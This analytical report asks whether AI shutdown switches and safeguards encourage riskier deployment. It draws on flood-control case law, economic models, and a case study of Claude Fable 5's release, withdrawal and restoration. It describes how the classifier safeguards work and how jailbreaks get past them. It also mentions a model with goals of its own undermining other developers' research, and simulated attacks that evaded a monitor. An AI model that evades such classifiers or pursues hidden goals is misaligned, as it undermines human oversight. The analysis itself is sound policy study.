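Lettow ruled in 2019 that the government had in effect taken a flowage easement on all 13 upstream test properties and owed the owners compensation. On appeal, the Federal Circuit upheld that finding in *Ablan v. United States* (2025). It rejected the defence of necessity, which can excuse the government from paying for damage it does in an unforeseeable emergency. The Corps had known for decades that it would flood private land, and the judges reasoned that it had shifted flooding from some citizens to others. But they cancelled the awards for lost rent and temporary housing, and ordered a new valuation of the easement on one owner's property.

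The same court refused to rehear the case in April 2026. In July the government had still not decided whether to petition the Supreme Court, according to the U.S. Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2026), which sought to extend the deadline to September 4. The Chief Justice granted an extension the day after the application.

The downstream owners won in April 2026. Judge Loren Smith had dismissed their case in 2020, but the appeal court sent it back to him, and he then found both a temporary and a permanent taking (ELR, *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Controlled Reservoirs*, 2026). Casady (2026) reports in *Houston Property Owners Win Takings Case Over Hurricane Harvey Downstream Flooding* that thousands of lawsuits followed the storm.

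Compensating people whose land is flooded leaves the total cost of opening a flood defence much the same but changes who bears it, which can affect when officials decide to open it. They may wait too long if the government owes money to people it floods on purpose and nothing to people it fails to protect. Buying easements in advance avoids much of this problem, because the owners have already been paid by the time an official has to decide.

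### Keeping the gates usable

An easement would have been cheap in Houston. Buying all 8,000 acres outright at $10 an acre would have cost $80,000, which grows to only about $3 million at 5 percent interest over 75 years. Harvey did roughly a hundred times as much damage to the homes there. The Corps' original calculation was wrong because the Corps assumed the land would stay pasture. By 1995, when the Corps looked again at buying, the land had thousands of buildings on it. The Federal Circuit noted that the government could have bought the land or the easements as early as it chose.

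Paying owners in advance does not reduce the damage a flood does to a house, so the government also has to keep houses off the land. Birds Point stayed agricultural, but this may be because rural Missouri had no fast-growing city nearby, rather than because of the easements. After the 1998 flood, China tried to reverse settlement in the Yangtze basin. By 2002 it had moved 2.4 million people and removed 1,461 polders, which are low-lying areas enclosed by embankments. This made room for 13 billion cubic metres of floodwater, but about 1.9 million people still lived in the remaining polders in 2015.

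Warnings did little in Houston. The Corps gave dozens of public talks about the reservoirs, and public maps showed the danger to anyone who could read them. From the early 1990s, Fort Bend County, which contains part of the Barker reservoir, required a notice on the plans of new subdivisions. Yet none of the owners in the upstream case knew that their property was inside a reservoir. Lettow found that noticing the warning on those plans would take "an uncommonly attentive eye". The Corps had predicted in 1992 that residents would forget the threat or never hear of it as homes changed hands. A clause in an AI provider's terms of service that reserves the right to withdraw a model would probably do as little to make customers prepare.

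Written triggers worked better in some places than in others. In Houston, the Corps began releasing water less than two days after it had expected no releases. At Birds Point, the Corps took days to follow a plan it already had, and at Jingjiang the gates stayed shut even after the river passed the written level. The Houston manual specified how much water to release at each height, so staff could start small and open the gates further as the water rose. At Birds Point, Walsh had to choose between leaving the levee intact and blowing it up.

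Practice may also have helped. In Houston, staff close the gates whenever an inch of rain falls downstream of the dams within a day, so they get regular practice. At Birds Point, nobody had used the floodway for 74 years. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of practice from the effects of having a written schedule or, in Houston, gates that can be shut again. An AI provider could copy all of these features by limiting a model in stages, on a written schedule, and rehearsing each stage while little depends on it.

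The Corps built one stretch of the Birds Point levee lower than the rest so that a high enough river would spill over it without anyone giving an order. After the 2011 flood, the Corps patched the gap to 55 feet, and in 2012 it restored the stretch to its original 60.5 feet. The river now has to reach that higher level before it spills over, so in most floods the farms again stay dry unless someone orders the explosives.

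## Would AI developers and users take more risk? Models and experiments

Levees sped up building on American floodplains, and a shutdown switch might similarly lead an AI developer to take more risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists reasons why a company might deploy a system that later seeks power in ways nobody intended. One is that its managers expect to contain or correct the misbehaviour, though Carlsmith does not estimate how often this would happen. Economic models can show how large the effect could be and what it depends on. Studies of drivers and of players in a simulated AI race give some idea of whether people behave as the models assume.

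### How more safety work can lower the chance of survival

Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, modelled a single AI developer. The developer chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its system is or how widely it deploys it. Other people have already done an amount of safety work, *S*. Once deployed, the system either causes a catastrophe immediately or is safe, and the chance that everyone survives is

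*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*).

If the developer deploys nothing, *C* is zero and survival is certain. Raising *C* lowers the chance of survival, and raising *S* increases it for any *C* above zero.

The developer gets nothing in a catastrophe. If people survive, it gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the system. It therefore chooses *C* to maximise

(*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*).

A small increase in *C* raises the first factor by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the second by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer stops when the two are equal, which happens at *C* = *S* − *k*. (If *S* is less than *k*, it deploys nothing.) Putting this back into the first formula gives

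*P* = e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

When *k* is positive, this chance falls as *S* rises. The table uses *k* = 1, and its last column shows what happens if the developer cannot raise *C* above 1.

| Safety work, *S* | Developer's choice of *C* | Chance of survival | Developer's expected value | Chance of survival if *C* cannot exceed 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.61 |
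| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4.07 | 0.90 |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 halves the proportional loss from extra deployment. The developer then expands deployment until the proportional gain has also halved, which happens when *C* + *k* reaches 4, up from 2. Since *k* stays at 1, deployment (*C*) triples from 1 to 3. Deployment has grown more than safety work, so the chance of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47.

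The result depends on *k*. If life without AI were worth no more to the developer than a catastrophe, *k* would be zero, *C* would grow in proportion to *S*, and the chance of survival would stay at 0.37 however much safety work people did. A developer that values the present world more highly starts out more cautious, so it has more room to become less cautious.

The developer in this model makes no mistake, and its expected value rises in every row. It also bears the loss from a catastrophe, so this is risk compensation without moral hazard. Other people may still be worse off from its choice if they get less of the benefit than the developer does.

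Trammell also considers a developer that misjudges the risk. Suppose it believes people have done twice as much safety work as they have. At *S* = 2, it chooses *C* = 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. A company that overrated its shutdown switch would make this kind of error.

Trammell explains this effect by comparing safety work to a better way of growing carrots. The better method makes carrots cheaper, so people buy more of them, and they may buy more or fewer potatoes. Similarly, safety work reduces how much safety a developer gives up for each extra unit of capability. It doesn't help a developer that deploys nothing, and it helps more as deployment grows.

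He therefore suggests looking for safety measures that protect modest deployments more than ambitious ones. One example would be a switch that worked on one company's servers but could not reach a system spread around the world. It would discourage expansion only if the company knew where the switch stopped working.

### Is fear of accidents holding AI back?

The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on letting *C* grow without limit. With *C* capped at 1, raising *S* from 2 to 4 increases the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.78, because the developer cannot raise *C* above the cap. Trammell considers unlimited *C* a strong assumption. In practice, a company eventually gains little from making a product more powerful or selling it more widely, even without safety concerns.

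He gives aeroplanes as an example. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements therefore led to more accidents by making flying popular. Once planes were in wide use, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight, since airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

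The offset is therefore large only where fear of accidents is holding deployment back. A commenter on Trammell's post called this condition "meaningful restraint" and doubted that AI developers met it. If developers were already going almost as fast as they could, safety work would simply make people safer. The commenter added that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes one unusually optimistic developer less likely to press ahead. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change as AI became more dangerous.

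By 2026, AI developers had shown some signs of restraint. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence of their long-term effect was limited. In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. But the accord sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

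None of this settles the disagreement. A company might add safeguards to a model it would otherwise have held back, in which case the safeguards led to a wider release. Or it might add them to a model it was going to release anyway, in which case they only reduced the risk. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the company would have done without the safeguards.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model in which companies trade safety against performance. In this model, safety improvements reduce risk most reliably when companies are not safety-conscious, because such companies are already close to their maximum performance. Safety-conscious companies have more room to respond by taking risks. Modeling Cooperation nevertheless considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice, because in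 its model this requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins the competition. Trammell also expects that added risk-taking would offset only part of the safety gain in most cases, partly because developers take time to respond.

### The climber argument, premise by premise

Cappelen and colleagues' analogy of the doomed climber leads to a more sweeping conclusion than Trammell's model. The chalk takes the climber higher by postponing her fall, even if she becomes no bolder. Their argument rests on the three assumptions described earlier, which they call certain failure (AI will fail), getting worse (the failure will be worse the more powerful AI is by then) and comparison (safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it fails). They state the last two as expectations, so the argument does not depend on knowing exactly how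 bad a given failure would be. A fourth premise, common decency, is that we shouldn't do what we expect to make things go worse.

They suggest counting an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They do not extend the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

An optimist rejects the premise that failure is certain and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that approaching perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, while causing damage does not. Powerful AI might help with safety, but its abilities to protect and harm people would both fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough.

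These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but imperfect safety does not make failure certain. If the chance of failure were 10 percent this year and halved each year after, the total chance would stay below 20 percent forever. The premise that failure is certain holds only if the yearly risk stops falling or falls too slowly. The argument about fallible people supports this but does not prove it.

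Other critics, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, object to judging a safety measure only by the first failure. Some think a larger failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make each climb worse, repeating the climb only adds to the harm. Other holists think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative to rely on.

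A third group of holists imagines a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack will be fifteen times deadlier, but we should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but doubt that AI disasters are so predictable. If the village were destroyed, the town might take precautions that prevent the second attack. Safety might also attract funding to AI and make the final disaster happen sooner.

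They present this third reply as a challenge to the comparison premise, but the example undermines the getting-worse premise. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, as the comparison premise requires, yet fewer people die in total. The same was true of the protected town in the earlier flood example.

### Does a working shutdown break the argument?

A shutdown switch is mainly a form of mitigation because it limits the damage from a failure. It is therefore directly relevant to the getting-worse premise.

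Cappelen and colleagues have the same doubts about mitigation as about prevention, and add that some damage, such as death, cannot be undone. They also argue that mitigation can change when failures happen. Suppose the harm from a failure grows with the square of the year in which it happens, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to happen in year 5 or year 15, the average is still year 10, but the expected harm rises to 125 units.

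Cappelen and colleagues concede that climbing with handles fixed to the cliff "could be a great idea". The climber would get higher, but she could also grab the handles to slow her fall, so we could no longer tell from the height of the fall how badly she would be hurt.

A shutdown switch reduces expected harm only if it works well enough to make up for the wider deployment it encourages. Suppose that harm is proportional to how widely a company deploys its system. Without a switch, the company deploys 10 units, and a failure does 10 units of harm. With a switch, it deploys 30 units. If the switch always works and prevents 80 percent of the harm, a failure does 6 units of harm, which is less than without the switch, so the getting-worse premise is false. If the switch works only half the time, the expected harm is 18 units, and the premise holds. Expected harm is the same with or without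 the switch if it works five times out of six.

This standard could be hard to meet. In the simulated attacks described earlier, a switch that depended on an alarm from Anthropic's monitor would have fallen well short of it. Real failures might be easier to notice than those attacks, but operators would still have to act on the alarm.

### Technology that is easier to abandon

The ability to shut a technology down also lets people try it and give it up if it turns out badly, a benefit that the climber argument leaves out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that it may be unable to abandon. Their example is the use of language models in schools, which might be impossible to reverse even once the models were clearly harming learning.

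In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology has a chance *η* (eta) of being unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when

extra output now > *μλ* × *η* × loss if stuck.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology will prove disastrous at some point, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and more sectors should switch. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

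They do not discuss the effect of a lower *η* in detail, but it follows from the formula. If a sector is less likely to get stuck, the right-hand side is smaller and the sector should adopt sooner. Total damage can then rise or fall, because each sector is less likely to be stuck but more sectors are using the technology.

Their numerical example shows how this works. They set the initial probability of a disaster at 20 percent and let the damage in a sector range from one to five times its output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year and, in one version, the new one grows by 2.6 percent. Applying their formula to year 30 of that version gives the following results.

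| Chance of being stuck, *η* | Sectors that should have adopted | Sectors stuck if a disaster strikes | Yearly damage, as a share of output with full adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 29% | 15% | 23% |
| 25% | 73% | 18% | 45% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 15% |

Cutting the chance of being stuck from 50 to 25 percent almost doubles the damage from a disaster. This levee effect occurs even though the planner counts every cost. The planner is still right to adopt sooner, because the extra output is worth more than the added expected damage. Once every sector has adopted, as in the last two rows, making reversal easier can only reduce the damage. Trammell's capped model shows the same pattern.

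Private firms adopt faster than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the damage a firm bears is the square root of the damage to society. With *η* at 50 percent, about 92 percent of sectors adopt by year 30, and a disaster would then do damage equal to 130 percent of output. With *η* halved, all sectors adopt by then, but the damage falls to 75 percent of output. Easier reversal helps here because nearly all sectors would have adopted anyway.

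These figures assume that *η* has fallen. A kill switch may make a system technically easy to turn off but leave schools or hospitals with no other way to work. If the planner believes that *η* is 25 percent when it is still 50 percent, adoption reaches 73 percent and the damage is 89 percent of output, almost four times what it would have been without the mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman also treat *η* as fixed, but in practice it would probably rise as more people came to depend on the technology.

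The same mistake could weaken regulation. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a tax, proportional to *η*, that would make firms adopt at the right speed. A government that wrongly believed a switch had halved *η* would halve the tax too.

### Racing against other developers

Competition gives developers another reason to offset a safety gain by taking more risk. Gan modelled three companies racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and arriving earlier improves its chance of leading the market. In Gan's main scenario, racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would reduce this to 63 percent if nobody sped up, but the companies do speed up, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, speeding up offset between 26 and 34 percent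 of the gain. These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. Competition among an AI developer's customers may have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that buy access to an AI system and bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. These firms will pay more for a safer system, and competition between them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety.

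*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

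Unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The chance was highest for players who always chose unsafe development, at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on their group. If people weigh risk as Trammell's developer does, players in groups with a higher maximum should have made fewer unsafe choices.

The 60 and 90 percent groups did not differ significantly in the planned comparison. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. In analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead.

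If people in a race pay little attention to the size of a risk, a safeguard that reduces it should not make them much more reckless. The experiment can therefore be read as evidence that extra risk-taking would not cancel much of a safeguard's benefit. But players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, so many of them could not have become much more reckless at a lower risk. Players facing a maximum risk of 10 percent also seemed to take more risks than the other two groups, though the difference was not statistically significant from the second round onwards. A safeguard that made a large risk small might therefore still change behaviour.

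The risk in this game also fell only on the player who took it. A developer whose failure would hurt everyone has less reason to be careful than that player did. In theory, falling behind does not always make people reckless either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's 2022 model of a race between states, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if its rival is only moderately hostile.

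### Drivers and safer cars

Research on drivers offers a much longer record of how people respond to safety measures. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several car safety features, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. But in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers' behaviour had offset the gain almost completely. His data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

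Other researchers soon challenged this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several studies had found substantially fewer deaths among people in cars. The *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. It also reconstructed his equations for deaths over time and found them unstable.

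Later estimates of the offset were much lower. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

Seat-belt laws provide a separate test, because US states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing seat belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the government's road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts led to riskier driving. Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and linked the stricter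 laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in cars.

The figure for people in cars would not refute Peltzman by itself, because he also thought the rules had saved some of those people. Cohen and Einav's result for all traffic deaths is stronger evidence against a full offset. Together, the later studies make a small offset much more likely than a complete one, at least for ordinary drivers. Trammell warns that studies may miss part of the effect if drivers take years to notice that their cars are safer.

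Trammell cites research with especially strong evidence for a large offset in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. He suggests this is because racing drivers have more to gain from speed. Going a little faster may win them the race, whereas it only gets an ordinary driver home a few minutes earlier. An AI company competing to release the best model is probably closer to the racing driver, although studies of cars can't show how close.

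### Users who can adjust or undo

People may also rely more on an automated system when they have some control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to choose between making their own forecasts and using those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the adjustment allowed made relatively little difference.

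This suggests that a shutdown switch could encourage people to use an AI system even if the switch gave them little real control. But in these experiments, participants who could adjust the algorithm made better forecasts, because they used it more and it was more accurate than they were. Adjusting forecasts also keeps a person involved in the work, while someone who relies on an off switch may stop paying attention until something goes wrong.

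An undo function is closer to a shutdown, because people use it after a mistake. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that easy-to-use, reliable undo functions may make the developers of AI agents less careful. Before an agent acts, it can estimate how likely it is that the action matches what the user wanted. If the estimate is too low, it can ask the user first. Users get tired of these questions and start approving everything. If mistakes are easy to reverse, a developer may let the agent act on its best guess more often without asking.

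Suppose asking the user costs $1 of their time and a mistake costs $20. The agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5 percent. If an undo function reduces the cost of a mistake to $2, the agent should ask only when the chance is above 50 percent. It will make many more mistakes, which is sensible as long as the undo function works. If the function fails one time in five, a mistake costs $5.60 on average, and the agent should ask whenever the chance is above about 18 percent.

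Some mistakes cannot be undone. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then passes the application to the letting agency's own agent, which demands the user's full bank history. A security monitor stops the process and protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to explain the choice before stopping, so that the user can decide which loss to accept.

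Bhatia and Neuman also propose that every undo should permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it, much as airlines record near misses. This would give developers a reason to prevent even mistakes that are easy to reverse. They call the loss of care a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet measured it in AI agents. A developer could test it by giving some agents an undo function and others none, then comparing how often each group acts without asking and how much harm remains after any undo.

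## Claude Fable 5: released with safeguards, withdrawn and restored

In Trammell's model, safety work raises total risk only where fear of a disaster is holding deployment back. Anthropic was in roughly that position in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, and credited new safeguards for the release. Fable 5 went offline three days later because of a US government order.

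### Why Anthropic held back one model and released the next

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog). It wanted users to have models of this class eventually, but first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test them on a less dangerous model. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months separated the two decisions.

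This is good evidence that safeguards led to a wider release. Anthropic named the missing safeguards as the obstacle before it had them, so it did not invent the explanation afterwards. It also chose to wait, noting in its technical report on Mythos Preview that its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back.

Other things changed between April and June, however. By June, the restricted release had given defenders some time to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Fable 5 also cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to offer widely. Without the safeguards, Anthropic might still have released Fable 5 a few months later.

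Exposure grew in any case, from a small group of organisations to anyone with an account. The effect on total risk is less clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the new model, concludes that the safeguards significantly reduce the risk of someone using the model to develop new biological or chemical weapons, compared with releasing it without safeguards. But to look for a levee effect, we need to compare the release with keeping the model restricted, because that is what Anthropic had done before.

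According to the report, general access opened two new ways for the model to cause harm if it pursued goals of its own. It could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments, once they used it. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from such behaviour as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It rated the risk of catastrophe from new biological or chemical weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. Part of the weapons risk is that a hostile state might steal the model, which could happen even without a public release. Anthropic therefore judged that risk rose somewhat, but its ratings don't show how much of the increase came from releasing the model and how much from building it.

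### What the safeguards do

Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for dangerous requests and answers. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building advanced AI, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier detects one of these in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

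Anthropic released the same underlying model to Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

Users can sometimes trick a classifier with what is called a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to do one forbidden thing, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of searching, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, so it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A minor jailbreak would then unlock only those requests. As a result, the classifiers also blocked biologists and programmers whose ordinary questions looked suspicious.

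These safeguards mostly prevent misuse while leaving the model running. They are more like a levee than a shutdown switch, because they act on every request without anyone deciding to use them. So the release of Fable 5 is evidence about protection in general. To show that a shutdown switch has the same effect, we would need evidence that Anthropic released the model partly because it could withdraw it.

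### Policies that tie release to safeguards

A fixed rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a danger threshold if it had put the required safeguards in place and tested the model's abilities again. If it could not install the safeguards at once, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

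The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as it says publicly that it is doing so.

Both rules allow, but don't require, a company with better safeguards to release a model it would otherwise have had to delay. If the company always releases the model, it uses up some of the safety gain, much as Trammell's developer does. The rules limit this loss because the risk from each model is supposed to stay below a fixed line. But several models just below the line could still add up to a large risk, and the line offers little protection if the company measures the risk badly.

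Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now relies more on judgement. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect a week after Fable 5 returned, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development. The company must publish regular reports explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

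Weighing benefits makes sense for the same reason it did in Hallegatte's floodplain model. It also gives Anthropic more room to accept a higher risk for a more useful model. The policy is stricter where the company has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, and requires it to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

### Did the ability to withdraw the model matter?

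Anthropic's stated reasons for releasing Fable 5 do not show that the ability to withdraw it influenced the decision. In the launch announcement, Anthropic relies on the classifiers, the outside testing and a new rule that it would keep customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate attacks, and does not mention withdrawal. The policies also do not make the ability to withdraw a model a condition of release, although Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate.

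The closest thing to such evidence is Anthropic's plan to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect and stop an attack before anyone used it at scale. This plan depends on being able to act after release, by cutting off an attacker or retraining a classifier. A company that had let anyone download its model could do neither. So a limited power to intervene was part of the case for releasing Fable 5, but stopping one attacker is a much smaller step than withdrawing the model from everyone.

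Managers may also take the ability to withdraw a model so much for granted that they never mention it in writing. Internal documents like those from the Houston lawsuits could show whether anyone at an AI company argued for an early release because the company could reverse it. Until such evidence appears, the idea that shutdown switches affect release decisions is a plausible guess.

### Nineteen days offline

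*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on June 10, the day after the launch, a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated the model's safety controls. Anthropic instead attributes the government's action to a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

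The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent it. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company cut off access for everyone. According to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

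All other Claude models stayed online, including Opus 4.8.

Anthropic obeyed but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which other public models could do without any jailbreak. It argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

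On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, so customers still faced a small inconvenience after the shutdown ended.

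### Was the shutdown worth its cost?

The use threshold is *K* / *L*, the cost of a shutdown divided by the loss it would prevent. If attackers can do most of the same damage with other models, shutting one down prevents little of the loss, so the threshold rises. In the earlier example, a shutdown that cost 1 and prevented 100 units of harm had a threshold of 1 percent. If attackers could do 95 percent of that harm with other models, the shutdown would prevent only 5 units, and the threshold would be 20 percent.

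This was in effect Anthropic's argument. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the shutdown did little to protect anyone from this technique.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, though, and the government never published its own reasoning. Officials may also have worried less about this jailbreak than about the chance of larger gaps, since outsiders had found this one within days. Nobody could rule that out on the evening of June 12, and building and testing a better classifier took time. A shutdown is also least disruptive when a model is new, because few people rely on it yet. These are reasonable arguments for shutting down first and investigating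 afterwards, but they support a short pause better than a nineteen-day one.

The order also affected many more people than its wording required. Anthropic could have kept the model running for Americans if it had been able to verify nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such controls would make the next order less disruptive in the United States. They might also make it easier to issue, because American officials have little reason to consider the disruption to foreign users.

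### What customers lost

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* describes the tech world as "scrambling", which is only an impression. Subscribers' losses are easier to describe. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions from June 9 to June 22 and charge extra after that, but the shutdown took away ten of those 14 days. When the model returned, most subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until July 7, which partly made up for the loss.

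Anthropic's revenue suggests that few customers left for good. Its annualised revenue, which projects a year's sales from a recent period, grew 38 percent across the shutdown, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to figures that Willison collected. But these figures leave out June, and Anthropic released another model, Opus 5, on July 24. Revenue would also not reflect the harm to a firm that paid as usual but lost a week's work.

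Customers had alternatives to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 already answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, so anyone who had triggered a classifier had used Opus 4.8. Rival companies also offered strong models. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made it untenable for Anthropic to leave its best model out of subscriptions. The Glasswing partners could presumably return to Mythos Preview, which the order did not name and which Anthropic considered only slightly weaker than Mythos 5 in most cases.

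Most customers therefore had to go back to the tools they had used on June 8 when Fable 5 was shut down. That was a real loss, but they had had little time to become dependent on the model, since few firms can dismiss staff or abandon old software in three days.

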